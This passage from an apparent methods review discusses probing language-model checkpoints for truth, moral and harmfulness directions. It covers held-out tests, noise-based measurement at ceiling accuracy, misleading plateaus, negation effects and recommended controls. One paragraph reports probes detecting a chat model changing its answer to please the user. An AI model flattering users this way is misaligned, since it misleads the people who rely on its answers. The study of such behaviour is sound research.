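Reblitz-Richardson used a held-out-construction test to check whether the probe on the mild-word pairs detects more than individual words. The pairs come in four types, according to whether the moral difference lies in an action's motive, its target, its consequence or the role of the person involved. The test fits a probe on three types and scores it on the fourth, which shares almost no label-deciding words with the other three. Learning to associate "protect" with one label and "humiliate" with the other therefore doesn't help the probe on the fourth type. In the finished model, the probe scored 85% on the held-out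 type, averaged over the four, and the word-count classifier scored 60%.

The pleasantness of individual words, which has little to do with morality, could still explain some of the probe's success, but probably not all of it. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasant words, and "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant, so a model that has learned which words are pleasant could pass the test without combining their meanings. According to the table, this model could separate pleasant from unpleasant adjectives by step 2,000. But in some pairs the moral version has the less pleasant word, as when someone gives a last loaf to a "hungry" stranger instead of a "wealthy" one, and the probe scored at least 80% on every held-out type.

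On the training checkpoints, the held-out test score is 55% at step 0, 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% from step 9,000. It passes 70% by step 3,000, earlier than the ordinary probe does on the same pairs. The most likely reason is that the ordinary score averages over all layers, including poor ones. If so, the averaging alone delayed the measured onset by 2,000 steps, or 4.2 billion tokens.

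Reblitz-Richardson also describes, but does not run, three standard controls: testing on loaded words left out of the fitting data, testing on paraphrases, and changing the sentences so that a surface feature such as length no longer correlates with the label. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the held-out-construction test makes the first and third unnecessary. That is reasonable for the mild-word pairs, but no comparable evidence supports the onset at step 1,000.

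The equivalent test for truth is to hold out whole relations, as Wu and Wei did. It also helps to balance the dataset so that every subject and every answer appears equally often in true and false statements. A word-count classifier then stays at chance, because it can only add up scores for the separate words.

### When accuracy has reached its ceiling

On the loaded-word pairs, accuracy was 94% at step 4,000 and 95% at step 36,000. Once a probe is nearly always right, its accuracy can't show further development, so an experimenter might conclude that it had stopped. Wu and Wei found the same problem with public safety data sets. On some of them, 32 labels were enough to bring a probe on Qwen2.5-7B, a fully trained model, close to its ceiling.

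Reblitz-Richardson's remedy is to add random noise to the test activations and record how much it takes to break the probe. The critical noise σ* is the smallest σ, on a grid from 0.1 to 100, at which

accuracy(h + ε) < 60%, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

where h is the activation and every entry of the noise ε has standard deviation σ.

For a linear probe, this measures how far the activations lie from the boundary. Noise affects the probe's classification only through its component along the probe's direction, which also has standard deviation σ. An activation at distance m on the correct side stays there with probability Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all activations lay at distance m on the correct side, accuracy would fall to 60% at a critical noise of about σ = 4m.

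Doubling the length of every activation in the network would double m and the critical noise without making the two classes any easier to tell apart. Activation size changes during pretraining, so an uncorrected critical noise can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the property being probed.

In raw units, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but this drop reflects smaller activations, not a more fragile distinction between true and false statements. Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations of each layer at each checkpoint to the same typical size, refitted the probes and repeated the test. The corrected average went from 13.8 to 15.0, a negligible change given that neighbouring noise levels on the grid differ by a factor of about three. The activations must therefore have shrunk roughly fourfold between the two checkpoints.

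The paper still concludes that a great deal changes after accuracy levels off. The corrected figures don't support this for pretraining, but they give some support to a smaller claim about fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson continued training the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on Darwin as a non-moral control. Probe accuracy ended at 74% to 75% all three times. The corrected critical noise was 1.37 after the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 after the two ordinary texts, but the 95% interval for the difference between the fables and the repeated statements barely excludes zero, running from 0.01 to 0.91.

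Nobody seems to have measured critical noise for truth across checkpoints. This measurement would be most useful for simple statements about cities and countries, where a large model separates true from false almost perfectly long before training ends.

### Smooth trends that look like plateaus or jumps

AUROC can't exceed 1, so each gain looks smaller as a probe improves. Wu and Wei illustrate this with seven finished Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and a probe that reads every layer at every token. The probe error fell from 0.18 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.056 for the 72-billion-parameter model. AUROC plotted against model size bends towards 1 and seems to level off, but error plotted against size on logarithmic axes lies close to a straight line, falling by about 14% with each doubling of model size.

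The same thing can happen along a training run. Imagine a probe whose error is 0.5 after 2 billion tokens and falls by 20% with every doubling of the text:

| Billion tokens | Probe error | AUROC | Gain in AUROC since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | |
| 8 | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.180 |
| 32 | 0.205 | 0.795 | 0.115 |
| 128 | 0.131 | 0.869 | 0.074 |
| 512 | 0.084 | 0.916 | 0.047 |

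The error falls by 36% from each row to the next, but the AUROC appears to plateau on a linear axis because it rises by only 0.047 over the last three-quarters of this run.

A threshold can make the same smooth improvement look like a jump. Suppose 20 relations have errors within 10% of this curve, and we count how many have an AUROC above 0.8. The count is 0 until about 25 billion tokens and reaches 20 by about 46 billion. This rise takes about 4% of the run and less than a doubling of the text, so it looks sudden on both a linear and a logarithmic axis, even though every relation improves steadily. Reblitz-Richardson's "encoding breadth", the share of layers with an accuracy of at least 60%, is a count of this kind.

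Coarse descriptions have a similar effect. Reblitz-Richardson describes the loaded-word probe as going from chance to its plateau within one interval of 1,000 steps, but the paper's figures are 59% at step 0, 73% to 76% at step 1,000 and 94% at step 4,000.

Plotting the error on a logarithmic axis also has drawbacks. If a share p of the labels is wrong in each class, even a perfect model has an error of p, so the curve flattens as it approaches p and again looks like a plateau. The axis also compresses the start of the curve. A drop from 0.50 to 0.45 may be the onset, but it takes up less space than a drop from 0.10 to 0.08. The logarithmic plot is better for checking whether a probe is still improving late in training, and the ordinary plot is better for finding where the improvement began.

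### When everything changes at once

A truth probe might also improve because the whole network is reorganising. Maruyama and Pace followed harmfulness directions through 39 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and its later versions. They describe the work as exploratory, and automatic screening on the forum LessWrong rejected their post about it, so the results need replication.

They took harmful prompts in seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, from one data set and harmless instructions from another. At layer 15 of each checkpoint, they computed a difference-of-means direction for each category. They had expected the AUROC to rise during training, but it was already about 0.9 near initialisation, when the weights were still random. A random network represents different words differently, and the two data sets use different words.

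When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. In another test, the harmless prompts were edited copies of the harmful ones with the same sentence structure. On that test, the untrained network scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and the AUROC rose more or less steadily with training. So for the same concept and the same checkpoints, one test set gave a curve with no onset and another gave a curve with a gradual onset.

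The AUROC curves for the seven harmful categories also nearly coincided, and the categories' average activations made large moves between the same checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace interpret this as evidence that much of the change is global. Part of the similarity could come from the design, because all seven directions use the same harmless prompts, and because the gap between checkpoints widens from 1,000 steps to 100,000, which makes a large move more likely for every category at once. But the harmless class followed the same path as the harmful ones, and neither flaw explains why activations for ordinary instructions and requests for weapons would move together.

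They then repeated the procedure for truth, using Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in. The AUROC started much lower than it had for harmfulness, rose gradually and came close to 1 only late in pretraining. This is some evidence that truth doesn't simply follow the general reorganisation. However, they chose layer 15 because it worked best for harmfulness in the finished assistant, and a layer that suits truth better might have given an earlier date. They also had no reworded version of the city statements.

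A checkpoint study of truth therefore needs control concepts, preferably with labels for the same sentences. For statements about cities, the controls could be whether the city is in Europe and whether its name comes early in the alphabet. If truth becomes readable at the same checkpoint as the continent, the model may have started to store facts about cities in general. For early training of OLMo-2 1B, the checkpoints at which Reblitz-Richardson's adjective and grammar pairs become separable would provide two more comparisons.

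As a different kind of control, Maruyama and Pace repeated their harmfulness fit 20 times with randomly assigned labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, about chance, but scores varied far more between fits at late checkpoints than at early ones. They attribute this to late networks separating the two kinds of prompt so strongly that a slight accidental imbalance in the random labels is enough to align the probe with the real distinction. Estimating the range of scores that chance can produce therefore requires many shuffles at each checkpoint. Without that range, a single value such as the 0.383 for untrained Pythia-6.9B is hard to interpret.

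### Affirmative and negated statements

In finished models, a truth direction learned from affirmative statements can fail on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement on topic i as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μᵢ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements and the other way for negated ones. In a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

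A difference-of-means probe fitted on affirmative statements finds t_G + t_P, up to a constant. The true and false negated statements differ by a multiple of t_G − t_P. The gap between their average scores is therefore proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe gets the negated statements backwards. If the two are equally long, it performs at about chance on them, and if t_G is longer, it also works on the negated statements.

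All three cases occur in one network, at different depths. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. The two shares were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and t_G had the larger share in the middle layers.

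t_P probably tracks something close to association. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of their statements with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. The correlation was +0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, because "France" is the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detects probable text will therefore look like a truth probe until it is tested on negated statements.

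The direction that separates true from false statements can also depend on model size. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter version they separated along a common direction. If early checkpoints resemble small models or early layers, the polarity-sensitive direction should form first and the general one later, but none of these studies followed either direction across checkpoints. The statements in the Pythia and OLMo-3 probing studies also appear to be affirmative, so the onsets they report could reflect either direction.

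An experimenter could date the general direction, t_G, with little extra work by fitting a probe on affirmative statements at each checkpoint and testing it on their negations. If the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, comes first, the AUROC on the negations will start at 0.5, fall towards 0 and later climb towards 1. It would pass 0.5 on the way up when t_G overtakes t_P. But an early model may not process "not" yet. Then a negated statement would have almost the same activation as the plain one, and the AUROC would also fall towards 0. A control probe fitted on the same activations to predict whether a sentence is negated would help to tell the two cases apart.

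A general truth direction may exist even if a probe fitted on one kind of statement fails on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes fitted on plain true and false statements barely detected a chat model changing its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but probes fitted on all kinds of truthfulness together did well on every kind. A direction can also generalize less well after pretraining. Probes fitted on factual, logical and similar statements detected these insincere answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in two Llama base models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

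The same study offers a better way to compare two directions than the angle between them. For probe directions w_A and w_B and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it computes

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

which is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same statements. This number explained 98% of the variation in how well probes carried over between data sets, against 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity. A low cosine similarity between an early and a late truth direction is therefore weak evidence that the two would classify statements differently.

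### Statements in unusual wording

A probe may score poorly on unusual wording because it was fitted on other wording, or because the model's activations don't separate true from false statements in that wording. To distinguish these explanations, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, refitted the probes on statements they had altered by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating them, putting the clauses in an unusual order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They tested ten finished models, including the base version of OLMo 7B.

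On a set of simple true and false statements, the probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The separation weakened in every model family and with every kind of probe tested as the sentences became less like ordinary text. It weakened even on multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, so missing facts can't fully explain the drop.

Haller and colleagues used a model's perplexity on a sentence to measure how unusual the sentence is. In the OLMo models, this measure agreed closely with how often the sentence's word sequences appear in the training data. Nearly every sentence is unusual to an early checkpoint, so a truth probe could fail early in training because the model doesn't yet handle the sentence well, even if it has already stored the fact. Probes would then succeed earlier on template sentences such as "The city of X is in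 Y" than on the same facts in less common wording. This is an extrapolation from finished models, but researchers could test it on the released checkpoints.

The prompt can also have an effect. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct changed the truth directions considerably and could make a probe generalize better to other factual statements. Two estimates of the onset may therefore differ only because one was made with such an instruction and the other on bare sentences.

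### Controls for a checkpoint study

1. Use minimal pairs in which every subject and answer appears equally often in true and false statements. Run a word-count classifier on them and date the onset from where the probe beats it.
2. Test on relations that the fitting data leave out, and on negated and reworded versions of the same facts.
3. Fit control concepts on the same sentences, at the same layers and tokens.
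4. Include the untrained network, and shuffle the labels at least 20 times at every checkpoint to see what chance can produce.
5. Keep the number of labels and the prompt fixed across checkpoints, and choose the layer afresh at each one, on data that the test doesn't use.
6. Plot AUROC and the logarithm of the probe error side by side. Where AUROC is close to 1, add critical noise, corrected for the size of the activations.
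7. Measure recall of the same facts at the same checkpoints.
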